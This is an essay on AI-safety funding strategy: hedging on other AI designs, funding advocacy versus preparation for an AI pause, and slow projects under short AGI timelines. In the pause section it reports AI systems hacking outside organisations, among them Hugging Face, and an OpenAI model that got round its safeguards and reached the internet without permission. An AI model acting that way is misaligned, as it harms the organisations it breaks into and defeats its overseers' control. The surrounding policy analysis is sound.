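Two inputs affect the expected cost of ending the hedge most. With the other inputs at their middle values, the expected cost rises from 0.3 to 1.5 if the share that carries over falls from 0.9 to 0.2. It rises from 0.2 to 1.7 if the chance that the new approach produces the first dangerous AI goes from 10% to 80%. Shortening the average warning from five years to one raises it only from 0.6 to 1.0.

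Nobody can do much now to find out which kind of AI will become dangerous first, but researchers can start testing how much of their work on language models applies to other kinds. They could try to reproduce ten findings about language models in systems that learn by trial and reward without copying human writing, such as some game-playing programs. Most importantly, they could check whether tests that predict a language model's behaviour also predict how these systems behave. Success would be only modest evidence that the work applies to the AI Byrnes fears, because these systems are much simpler. Repeated failure would be a good reason to keep more of the hedge.

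A funder who has to cut the hedge should start with work that language-model research duplicates, such as separate behavioural tests and general interpretability tools. She should also consider cutting work that would help with only one rival design, unless that design is unusually likely to succeed. She should be wary of paying for research into how the brain learns, even if it is cheap, because it could help someone build the AI that the hedge is meant to guard against.

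The core to keep is research on what an AI would want if it learned without imitating people, including the design of its reward function. This work overlaps least with language-model research and would probably take longest to redo. The core should also include someone who follows the small experiments that Byrnes thinks will lead to the new approach, since most safety researchers have little reason to read about them. The present hedge has fewer than 50 people, so it may already be little larger than a core. If so, a funder who agrees with the middle column should change what some of those people work on before she cuts their number.

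## Should advocacy and preparation for a pause continue when a pause looks unlikely?

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training new models over safety concerns, and Anthropic's chief executive asked Congress to slow down the whole industry. A binding international pause still looked unlikely at the end of November. A funder who sees a 5% chance of such a pause over the next few years must decide whether to keep funding advocacy and preparation, which people often treat as one kind of work.

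MIRI's governance researchers separate preparation from advocacy in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They call the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development an Off Switch, and the act of stopping it a Halt. They want a Halt, but argue that even people who don't should agree that humanity ought to be able to stop if it ever decides to. Preparation is work towards the Off Switch, such as drafting agreements and developing methods for checking that a rival has stopped training. Advocacy tries to make a Halt, or a weaker slowdown, more likely.

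### What each is worth

Preparation is an ordinary hedge, worth pA if a pause has probability p and preparation would make it better by A. Advocacy needs a different formula. If a campaign raises p by d, and a pause is worth V, the campaign is worth

dV − b.

Here b is the backlash, meaning any harm the campaign does whether or not a pause follows. For example, the campaign might turn possible allies against all safety work.

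The probability p does not appear in this formula. A p below C/A is enough to reject preparation, but a campaigner can accept that a pause is unlikely and still have a good case for advocacy. She needs to show that she can make a pause more likely and that a pause would be worth having.

Suppose preparation costs 1 and would add 20 to the value of a pause, as in the running example, raising it from 40 to 60. A pause is worth less without preparation because it might collapse as soon as one country suspected another of cheating. Suppose also that a campaign costs 0.5, causes no backlash and raises the chance of a pause from 5% to 6%.

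| What the funder pays for | Chance of a pause | Value of a pause | Expected value | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 40 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Preparation only | 5% | 60 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Advocacy only | 6% | 40 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Both | 6% | 60 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Preparation alone breaks even, and the campaign alone loses 0.1. Together they gain 0.1, because the campaign makes it more likely that someone will use the preparation, and the preparation makes the campaign's goal more valuable. This adds d × A, or 0.2, to the sum of their separate values. A funder who reviewed the two grants separately would cancel the campaign and see no clear reason to keep the preparation. Two foundations that each funded one of the grants could make the same mistake if they didn't consult each other.

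A low probability of a pause does count against advocacy if it makes the next percentage point harder to gain. Suppose a campaign multiplies the odds of a pause by the same factor whatever the starting odds. A campaign that raises the probability from 5% to 6% would then raise it from 1% to only 1.2%, but from 20% to more than 23%. With preparation in place, the campaign would be worth 0.13 starting from 1% and 2.0 starting from 20%, at a cost of 0.5 in both cases. Nobody has measured which pattern real campaigns follow. Laws and treaties often seem impossible until shortly before they are adopted, so a funder should probably expect most campaigning at very low odds to achieve little and a small part of it to matter a great deal later.

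### From an open letter to an industry slowdown

Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an open letter that more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed in March 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on.

A voluntary pause seemed even less likely after February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This condition makes sense for a company that fears stopping while others continue, but it also means Anthropic need not pause when competition is closest, which is when a company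 is most tempted to cut corners.

That summer AI companies began to disclose that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers, in incidents listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine days later Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three organisations, and Meta and Google later reported break-ins by their models. A second open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also appeared in July.

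In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting. Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

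Donald Trump refused. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later in September, his administration and several AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators but is voluntary.

### Where three kinds of pause stood in November

A delay by one company, a slowdown imposed by a national government and a binding treaty depend on different people. By the end of November, one company had delayed, a national slowdown had supporters in Congress, and a treaty had little behind it beyond some friendly talk.

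*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better ways of detecting misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models.

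These measures have a downside. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a year with six weeks taken out would still contain about 92 weeks of progress at the old rate. Investors evidently didn't panic, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although the company had been listed for only eleven days and the rise may have had other causes.

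The delays also show that a company's pledge to pause is weak evidence of whether it will slow down. Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its pledge, and it did so without a large lead. A funder who reacted to the broken pledge in February by sharply cutting her estimate of the chance of a pause would have overreacted.

The boldest proposal for a national slowdown is a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, reported on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Amodei proposes a milder law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The Republicans lost ground in the midterms, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions. But either law would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds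 vote in both houses to override his veto.

In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel between the United States and China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The American treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

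None of this limits what either country may train. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could control AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China had objected. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

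News about one kind of pause should change a funder's estimate of another kind only slightly. Suppose she gave a treaty a 3% chance before the delays by companies. If she thinks such delays were 90% likely if a treaty was coming and 60% likely otherwise, her estimate should rise to 4.4%. Trump's speech is evidence against a treaty, but leaders often denounce an agreement shortly before they negotiate one. If she thinks the speech was 70% likely if a treaty was coming and 95% likely otherwise, her estimate should fall to 3.3%, close to where it started.

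### Could a treaty hold?

People who think a treaty is impossible dispute both p and d, since campaigning can't bring about something that can't happen. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, suggests that competing incentives could prevent even an industry slowdown.

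Ord disagrees with people who call a US-China treaty impossible. In his interview with Wiblin, he argued that they assume the danger will stay as abstract and disputed as it is now. If AI improves gradually, leaders will be able to see what existing systems can do, and fear for their own families and countries may persuade them where arguments about extinction did not. He also thinks the main alternative to a treaty is unworkable, because if one country seemed about to build an AI that could neutralise the other's nuclear weapons, the other would have a strong reason to attack first.

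Ord's argument depends on progress staying gradual. Among the dangers of AI that improves AI, he lists a sudden jump that would skip the smaller accidents governments might learn from. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence for his view, since they frightened company executives into action, though they didn't persuade Trump.

Whether countries could check each other's compliance is a more technical question. Ord complains that many people who declare verification impossible have spent less than a day thinking about it. He recalls that when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up some of their bombers, they sawed the aircraft in half and left the pieces visible to the other side from above. Countries could perhaps destroy AI chips in matching numbers.

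In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a detailed proposal for what they call a hardwired pause. Governments would stop production of chips that can train new frontier models, and factories would instead make chips that can only run approved existing ones. The older chips would gradually go out of use. Some of the researchers explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* why they think the pause could last a decade or more. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and each machine fills 20 lorries and three cargo planes. Anyone who cheated would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to train a model well beyond today's best, and would have to convince the world that they were doing something else.

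The proposal's greatest weakness is that training is becoming more efficient, as its supporters partly acknowledge. Suppose a cheat needs 300,000 chips now and the number halves every year. After ten years about 300 would be enough, and inspectors could easily miss that many. The pause might slow this trend, because researchers could no longer test their ideas at full scale, but nobody knows by how much. The proposal also needs the cooperation of governments that are now competing over chips. It makes a treaty look more workable than it did in 2023, but not much more likely to be signed soon.

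### Would a pause do good?

Other objections concern V. Someone who accepts them could expect a pause and still refuse to campaign for it.

Amodei asks what people would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their faults would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. By September 2026, he thought researchers were learning a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, however, suggests that it could take decades to learn enough to resume development safely. If that is right, a two-year pause is worth little unless countries can extend it. For this reason, Ord prefers a moratorium, which would last until people made a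 compelling case for lifting it, to a pause that ends by itself.

A pause would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a long halt in AI research could mean many more deaths of that kind. The hardwired pause would reduce but not remove this loss, since people could keep using existing models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists slower benefits among the drawbacks of its favoured plan. Whoever controlled an Off Switch would also hold a great deal of power. The paper rates the plan's risks of misuse, war and losing control of AI as low, but rates its risk of locking in something bad, such as a permanent authoritarian regime, as medium.

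The objection about rivals applies mainly to one-sided pauses. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-month halt in the United States alone could use up half or all of that lead. Zack M. Davis made a similar point in mid-November at a Stop The AI Race protest of about a hundred people outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. He said that if Anthropic or the United States stopped alone, it would only help OpenAI or China to take a dangerous lead. HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* reports that the protesters therefore wanted a binding treaty between Washington and Beijing, similar to the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

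But a campaigner can't choose which pause she gets. Suppose her work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a treaty worth 60, one point to the chance of a national slowdown worth 15, and two points to the chance of a company delay worth 1. The campaign is worth 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.02, or 0.23, and most of this comes from the national slowdown, even if she campaigns only for a treaty. Now suppose the national slowdown would instead do 15 units of harm by letting a more reckless country take the lead. The same campaign is then worth −0.07. Someone who expects this harm should demand that any American limit take effect only when China accepts a similar one, and should not support bills without that condition.

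A pause might also make the eventual race worse. Companies could keep buying chips while they waited, and many developers could catch up to the permitted level and all start from there when the limit ended. Ord accepts that this could happen, but replies that a long moratorium might instead become normal and discourage investors from betting on its end, and that governments could also restrict chipmaking equipment. Both outcomes seem possible, but a rush is most likely after a short pause with a fixed end date, because investors would know how long they had to wait.

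### The price of asking

Campaigns can also damage their supporters' credibility, which raises b and may lower d. Much of the suspicion in 2026 fell on the companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepted that commercial racing was dangerous, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself. His argument is about who should control the pace, and it supports legislation better than carrying on as before. Alberto mentions readers who took the September essay for a marketing ploy, and quotes the state-run Global Times calling it an attempt "to curb China's AI development". If officials in Beijing believe that, an American company's appeal for a slowdown could make a treaty harder to reach.

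Nonprofit campaigners have no shares to sell, but they too can provoke opposition. Suppose the campaign in the table has a one-in-four chance of hardening opposition and lowering the chance of a pause by a point instead of raising it. Its average effect falls to half a point, which is worth 0.3 even with preparation in place. That is less than the campaign's cost of 0.5, so the funder should drop it. Without the campaign, preparation again only breaks even.

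Demanding too little carries a risk as well. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing but said the situation's urgency required practical solutions. If campaigners accept a few weeks' delay as success, politicians may think they have dealt with the problem. But if campaigners dismiss every delay as a publicity stunt, executives have less reason to announce another. Campaigners can probably avoid both problems by praising a specific measure and stating what it leaves undone.

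Preparation provokes much less hostility than advocacy. An inspection method that works can be useful even to people who distrust its inventors, if they can test it themselves. But Chinese officials might still suspect a trick if American campaigners designed the scheme alone, so it would be worth involving Chinese engineers early. Keeping the inspectors and the campaigners in separate organisations would also stop a backlash against the campaign from disrupting the preparation.

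### What could wait for a crisis?

If an AI disaster suddenly made a pause popular, governments might want a plan within months. Some advocacy and preparation could wait until then. Public rallies are the easiest part to restart, since a disaster would bring out far more people than any mailing list could. Lawmakers can also write a bill quickly. The bill to ban superintelligence appeared nine weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, although its drafters may have started earlier.

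Checks inside a willing company also seem fairly quick to set up. Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and by the end of November Anthropic had begun working with them. By then, METR had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. This is encouraging, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long it would take to inspect a secret data centre in a hostile country.

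Rival countries could not improvise a way to verify a pause. Engineers would have to design chips that can only run existing models, factories would have to make them, and each side would need time to make sure the other's chips had no hidden abilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists about 400 research questions, including how to monitor known data centres during a halt and how governments should respond to an AI emergency. Its authors expect to make progress on only a few of them. Personal trust between American and Chinese experts also takes years to build, so it is better to begin before a crisis.

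The difference is large when a crisis gives little warning. Suppose the warning averages six months and follows the exponential pattern used earlier, with C at 1, A at 20 and a restart cost of 2. The break-even credence is then 5% for a verification programme that would take three years to rebuild, and 21% for a drafting team that would take one month to reassemble. A funder who gives a pause a 10% chance should therefore keep the verification researchers and let most of the drafters go once they have filed their drafts.

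Verification work may also have some value without a pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that the ability to monitor AI development would help against terrorism and other threats to national security. That benefit would lower the break-even credence. The people who claim it want a Halt for other reasons, but a method for confirming what a data centre is doing would obviously be useful to a government that restricts remote access to chips.

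It is harder to decide whether to keep the campaign's policy staff. Their relationships fade quickly after they leave, and elections replace some of their contacts anyway. After the 2026 midterms, a campaign has new legislators to meet who have not yet committed themselves on AI. That is a better reason to keep these staff for another year than anything that happened in Shenzhen. The case for paying for more street protests is weaker. The mid-November rally drew about a hundred people, and about five days later the president it was addressed to rejected global rules altogether. One rally is a poor test, but its organisers should be able to say whom they expect to persuade and how they would know if they had succeeded.

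### Judging old bets by new events

A pause of some kind was more likely in November 2026 than in March 2023. That increase doesn't show that campaigners spent their money well in between, because the probability could have risen for reasons unrelated to their work.

Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He doesn't credit the 2023 letter, which he still thinks was premature. Campaigners may have helped in ways he didn't notice, for instance by preparing journalists and legislators to take the attacks seriously. A funder could check by asking legislative staff where they got their ideas, or by comparing the wording of bills with the drafts that campaigners had circulated. Without such evidence, she has very little information about d, even though she knows that p went up.

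Even a campaign that did contribute may have been a bad bet. Suppose a donor in 2023 expected her campaign to raise the chance of a pause by 0.1 percentage points. If a pause was worth 60, that increase was worth 0.06, but the campaign cost 0.5. If the campaign then reached the one journalist who changed a senator's mind, she was lucky, and a second donor who copied her would probably lose his money. Selection makes it harder to tell luck from good judgement. If twenty groups each back a different scenario with a 5% chance, on average one will turn out to be right, and conference organisers will invite that group to speak rather than the other nineteen.

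The same caution applies when the outcome is bad for campaigners. If the Miami meeting produces nothing and the next Congress passes no law, that won't show it was a mistake to prepare for a pause in November. The prepared material may still be useful in a later attempt. A funder who wants to learn from either outcome should write down her estimates of p, d, V and A, with her reasons, when she makes each grant.

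## Should work that pays off only if AI arrives late be dropped?

A pause would create time for slow projects, such as training new researchers or founding an institute. But in November 2026, several prominent forecasters concluded that AI would probably be able to take over AI research during 2027. A ten-year programme looks pointless to anyone who believes them.

### The case for concentrating on the next few years

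The 2026 LessWrong post on foundational beliefs for AI strategy argues that planners can ask more specific questions if they assume AI will come soon. Ten years ago, they could ask only in the abstract how to divide responsibility between the American government and companies. Now they can ask which decisions belong with the Trump administration and which with Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. The post predicts that Xi Jinping will govern China when AGI arrives and that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind will develop it. It also predicts very little trust between countries, and an American debate full of populism and worry about jobs.

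This makes plans more concrete. A planner can study what particular officials want and discard schemes that require a kind of government no country has. The post suggests, for instance, that Trump and Xi are old enough that a long pause would deprive them of their best hope of life-extending medicine. That is speculative, but a planner who thought only about governments in general would not consider it.

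A reply to Toby Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that early arrival is more dangerous, so work on it can prevent more harm, and that people think more clearly about events close to them. It also argues that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, but that the reverse is less true. This overlap raises the break-even credence for a late-arrival hedge, as it does for safety research on other kinds of AI.

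The LessWrong post still recommends a portfolio of strategies, because China might invade Taiwan or a hostile Congress might cripple the president. But these scenarios all concern the next few years, so a portfolio that covers only them would not prepare for AGI arriving in 2035.

### Who will be in charge?

The Kokotajlo forecast behind the post gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2029. Trump leaves office in January 2029, a little over halfway between those dates. If the probability rises evenly between them, AGI has about a 38% chance of arriving before he leaves, so somebody else will probably be president when it arrives.

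The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord broke down by presidential term supports the same conclusion. It gives only a 28% chance that a slightly different milestone will be reached during the current term.

Some of the post's other assumptions could still hold after Trump leaves office. For example, Xi may still govern China in 2033. But most become less reliable the later AGI arrives, so they tend to fail together. Suppose one organisation relies on the same administration being in office, another on the same companies leading, and a third on relations with China being much as they are today. Say each assumption has a 95% chance of holding if AGI arrives before January 2029 and a 40% chance if it arrives later. With a 38% chance of early arrival, each has a 61% chance of holding overall.

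Because the three depend on the same date, they all fail 13% of the time, compared with about 6% if they were unrelated. The shared date also raises the chance that all three hold, from 23% to 37%. A funder who supported all three organisations would have less protection than she thought. To diversify, she would need at least one grant that doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon.

### How much value does a slow project lose?

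In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Ord gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He applied these figures to the question of whether to write a book, which he thinks takes about five years from first plan to real influence. He saw a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline.

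Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, but he now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument. He also had doubts before writing *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, but readers have since told him that it led them to work on those threats. Giving What We Can, which he launched with Will MacAskill in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, has more than 10,000 members. These examples show that slow projects can succeed, but they provide little evidence of how often they do, because people rarely write about the books and organisations that failed.

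Ord grants that other considerations favour quick work. AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so direct work now is worth more, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If the field doubles in size before the book has its effect, and this halves the value of one more contribution, the book keeps 40% of its value instead of 80%. The table shows how much better a five-year project has to be than the best quick one, assuming the longer project is worth nothing if AI arrives first.

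| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value the project keeps | How many times better it must be | The same, if the field doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 20 |

Ord's forecast belongs in the top row. The Effective Altruism Forum reply gives AI a 50% chance of fully automating AI research within five years. That is an earlier milestone than Ord's, but the forecast suggests something like the second row. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI. A person's best option is often several times better than the next, which is enough for the second row but probably not for the fourth. Claims that a twentyfold advantage is common deserve suspicion.

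The table undervalues projects that produce something before they finish. A doctoral student may publish a useful paper in her second year, and a training programme may place its first graduates after one year. A funder worried about the deadline can ask for more early results, for example by having an author publish a book's main chapters as essays first.

Ord also thinks that preparation for early arrival is what governments, universities and civil society most lack. His complaint about neglected late arrival is about the much smaller community already working on AI's risks, which he suspects has gone beyond hedging and is betting on an early date, though he admits that the full range of its work is hard to know. Another reply on the forum disagrees, arguing that much of this community's research on problems other than alignment would be useless if AI came soon, and that hardly any of it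 addresses how those problems would be solved in that case. Both could be right, since people who constantly talk about early arrival can still choose projects that need a decade.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Eight months after Ord published his figures, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which led many people to expect AI sooner. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The forecasters all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

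They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. One of them, Kokotajlo, had earlier given essentially the same milestone only a 28% chance by January 2029, in Ord's reading. This forecast makes it much more plausible that Trump will be in office when AGI arrives. For someone who accepts the new figures, a five-year project started now is probably in the third or fourth row of the table.

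The speed of the change is a reason for caution. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their August model put the chance of the speed-up they infer from METR's report below 4%. The surprise justified a large revision, but it also showed that their model had been too confident. A planner who ended a ten-year programme in November might want to restart it after the next surprise.

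Many of the new forecasts also rest on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as their biggest single source. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The AI Futures Project used several methods, which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But one of them extended a chart that Anthropic had published about its own automation, so the methods are less independent than they appear.

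Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the influential forecasts implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures of the same quality, so METR and Naam may both be right about the companies they studied.

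Other well-informed people have moved towards earlier dates without going as far as the AI Futures Project. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to get governments' attention. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts of the previous 18 months had been too slow, which is another reason to take early dates seriously.

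A planner who can't decide between these views should average the chances that the project will be in time. If she gives equal weight to a forecast that leaves a five-year project 80% of its value and one that leaves it 20%, the project keeps 50% and must be twice as good as the quick alternative. Averaging the two thresholds in the table instead, 1.25 and 5, would give about 3 and lead her to reject too many slow projects.

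### Can the slow work wait?

A planner who drops work that is useful only if AI arrives late may be able to restart it, because if AI does arrive late, she will have years to notice and begin again. Postponing a project by two years therefore loses much less than the project's whole value. She is worse off only if AI arrives after the original project would have produced its benefits but before the postponed version does.

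Suppose a researcher wants to write a book that would take five years and do a two-year project that would help if finished before AI arrived. If Ord's probabilities are spread evenly between the dates he gives, the chance that AI has not arrived is about 93% after two years, 80% after five and 71% after seven. Doing the project first rather than second raises its chance of being finished in time from 71% to 93%, and lowers the book's from 80% to 71%. She should do the project first unless the book is worth at least two and a half times as much.

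The book also takes two and a half times as long, so she should start with whichever project is worth more per year of work. This holds as long as AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the seven years. If AI is more likely to arrive in the first few, as the November forecasts imply, the short project has a further advantage.

But some work can't wait. A movement that grows by 50% a year and starts two years late will always be less than half as large as it would have been. A student who turns down a doctorate may not get another offer, and a field that sends its experienced people elsewhere may have nobody to teach the next group. By contrast, a policy paper about the institutions of the 2040s can probably wait until 2029, when its author will know more about that decade.

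The planner should also decide when to reconsider. If nobody slows development, thezvi would be surprised, though not shocked, to reach the end of 2028 without something close to a superhuman AI researcher. Suppose the planner puts 70% on a fast view, which gives such a system an 80% chance of arriving by then, and 30% on a slow view, which gives it 5%. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, her probability for the slow view should rise from 30% to 67%. That would justify restarting much of the work she had postponed, so she should keep a list of it and stay in touch with the people who could do it.

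If AI were late because governments or companies had slowed it down, a planner would learn little about which view was right, but she would still have the extra time. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they got it, AI would arrive late even if the technology could have advanced quickly. Suppose the planner thinks AI has an 80% chance of arriving within five years if nobody slows it down, and that there is a 15% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that. Her chance of late arrival is then 32% instead of 20%. Someone who campaigns for a pause because they expect AI soon therefore has a reason to want some slow projects under way, since a pause is worth more if people are ready to use the time.

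### One researcher and the whole field

Ord would leave the hedging to the field as a whole. He thinks people who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or gain influence over a decade shouldn't give that up because AI might come first. This is sensible, since someone who half-finishes both a book and a crash programme may have achieved nothing useful. But it works only if individual choices add up to a reasonable division of labour.

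Suppose 40 people work on late arrival, and each additional person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number already there. At a 40% chance of late arrival, the fortieth person does as much good there as she would working on early arrival. If news then cuts the chance to 20%, she would do less than half as much good by staying as by switching to early arrival, so she should leave. But all 40 can make the same calculation, and if each assumes the others will stay, all 40 will leave.

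The best number to keep in this example is 15. Each departure makes the remaining people more valuable, and after 25 have left, nobody else has a reason to go. If all 40 leave at once, the first person to return would do about 15 times as much good as they would by working on early arrival, provided that one person could achieve anything alone. If a team needs at least five members to function, returning alone would achieve nothing, and the work may stay abandoned even though everyone agrees that somebody should do it. A funder would have to hire five people together to restart it.

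It also matters which 15 stay. If the 40 were in four teams of ten and each team shrank at the same rate, each would have three or four people left and be too small to work. Keeping one team of ten and another of five would cost the same.

People in this field are likely to leave late-arrival work at the same time because they read the same forecasts. Four days after METR published its report, thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had already moved many people towards earlier dates. If three foundations each have a 30% chance of dropping late-arrival work next year and decide independently, there is about a 3% chance that all three will drop it. If they all follow the same forecaster, the chance is 30%. A grantee with three funders may therefore feel secure even though its funding depends on one set of probabilities.

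The easiest remedy is for people to leave one at a time. A foundation planning to withdraw could tell the others six months ahead, so that they know what will be left before they decide. Teams could do the same before changing subject. This would also reveal how many people work on late arrival. Nobody seems to know that number, and any decision to leave should depend on it.

Disagreement about when AI will arrive can help too. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2038 will probably do better work on a ten-year programme than someone who expects it next year and stays on from a sense of duty. A funder who accepts the November forecasts could therefore pay a few people who reject them to continue the work. She should choose people whose project would lose most from a two-year gap, and fund enough of them in one place to form a working team.
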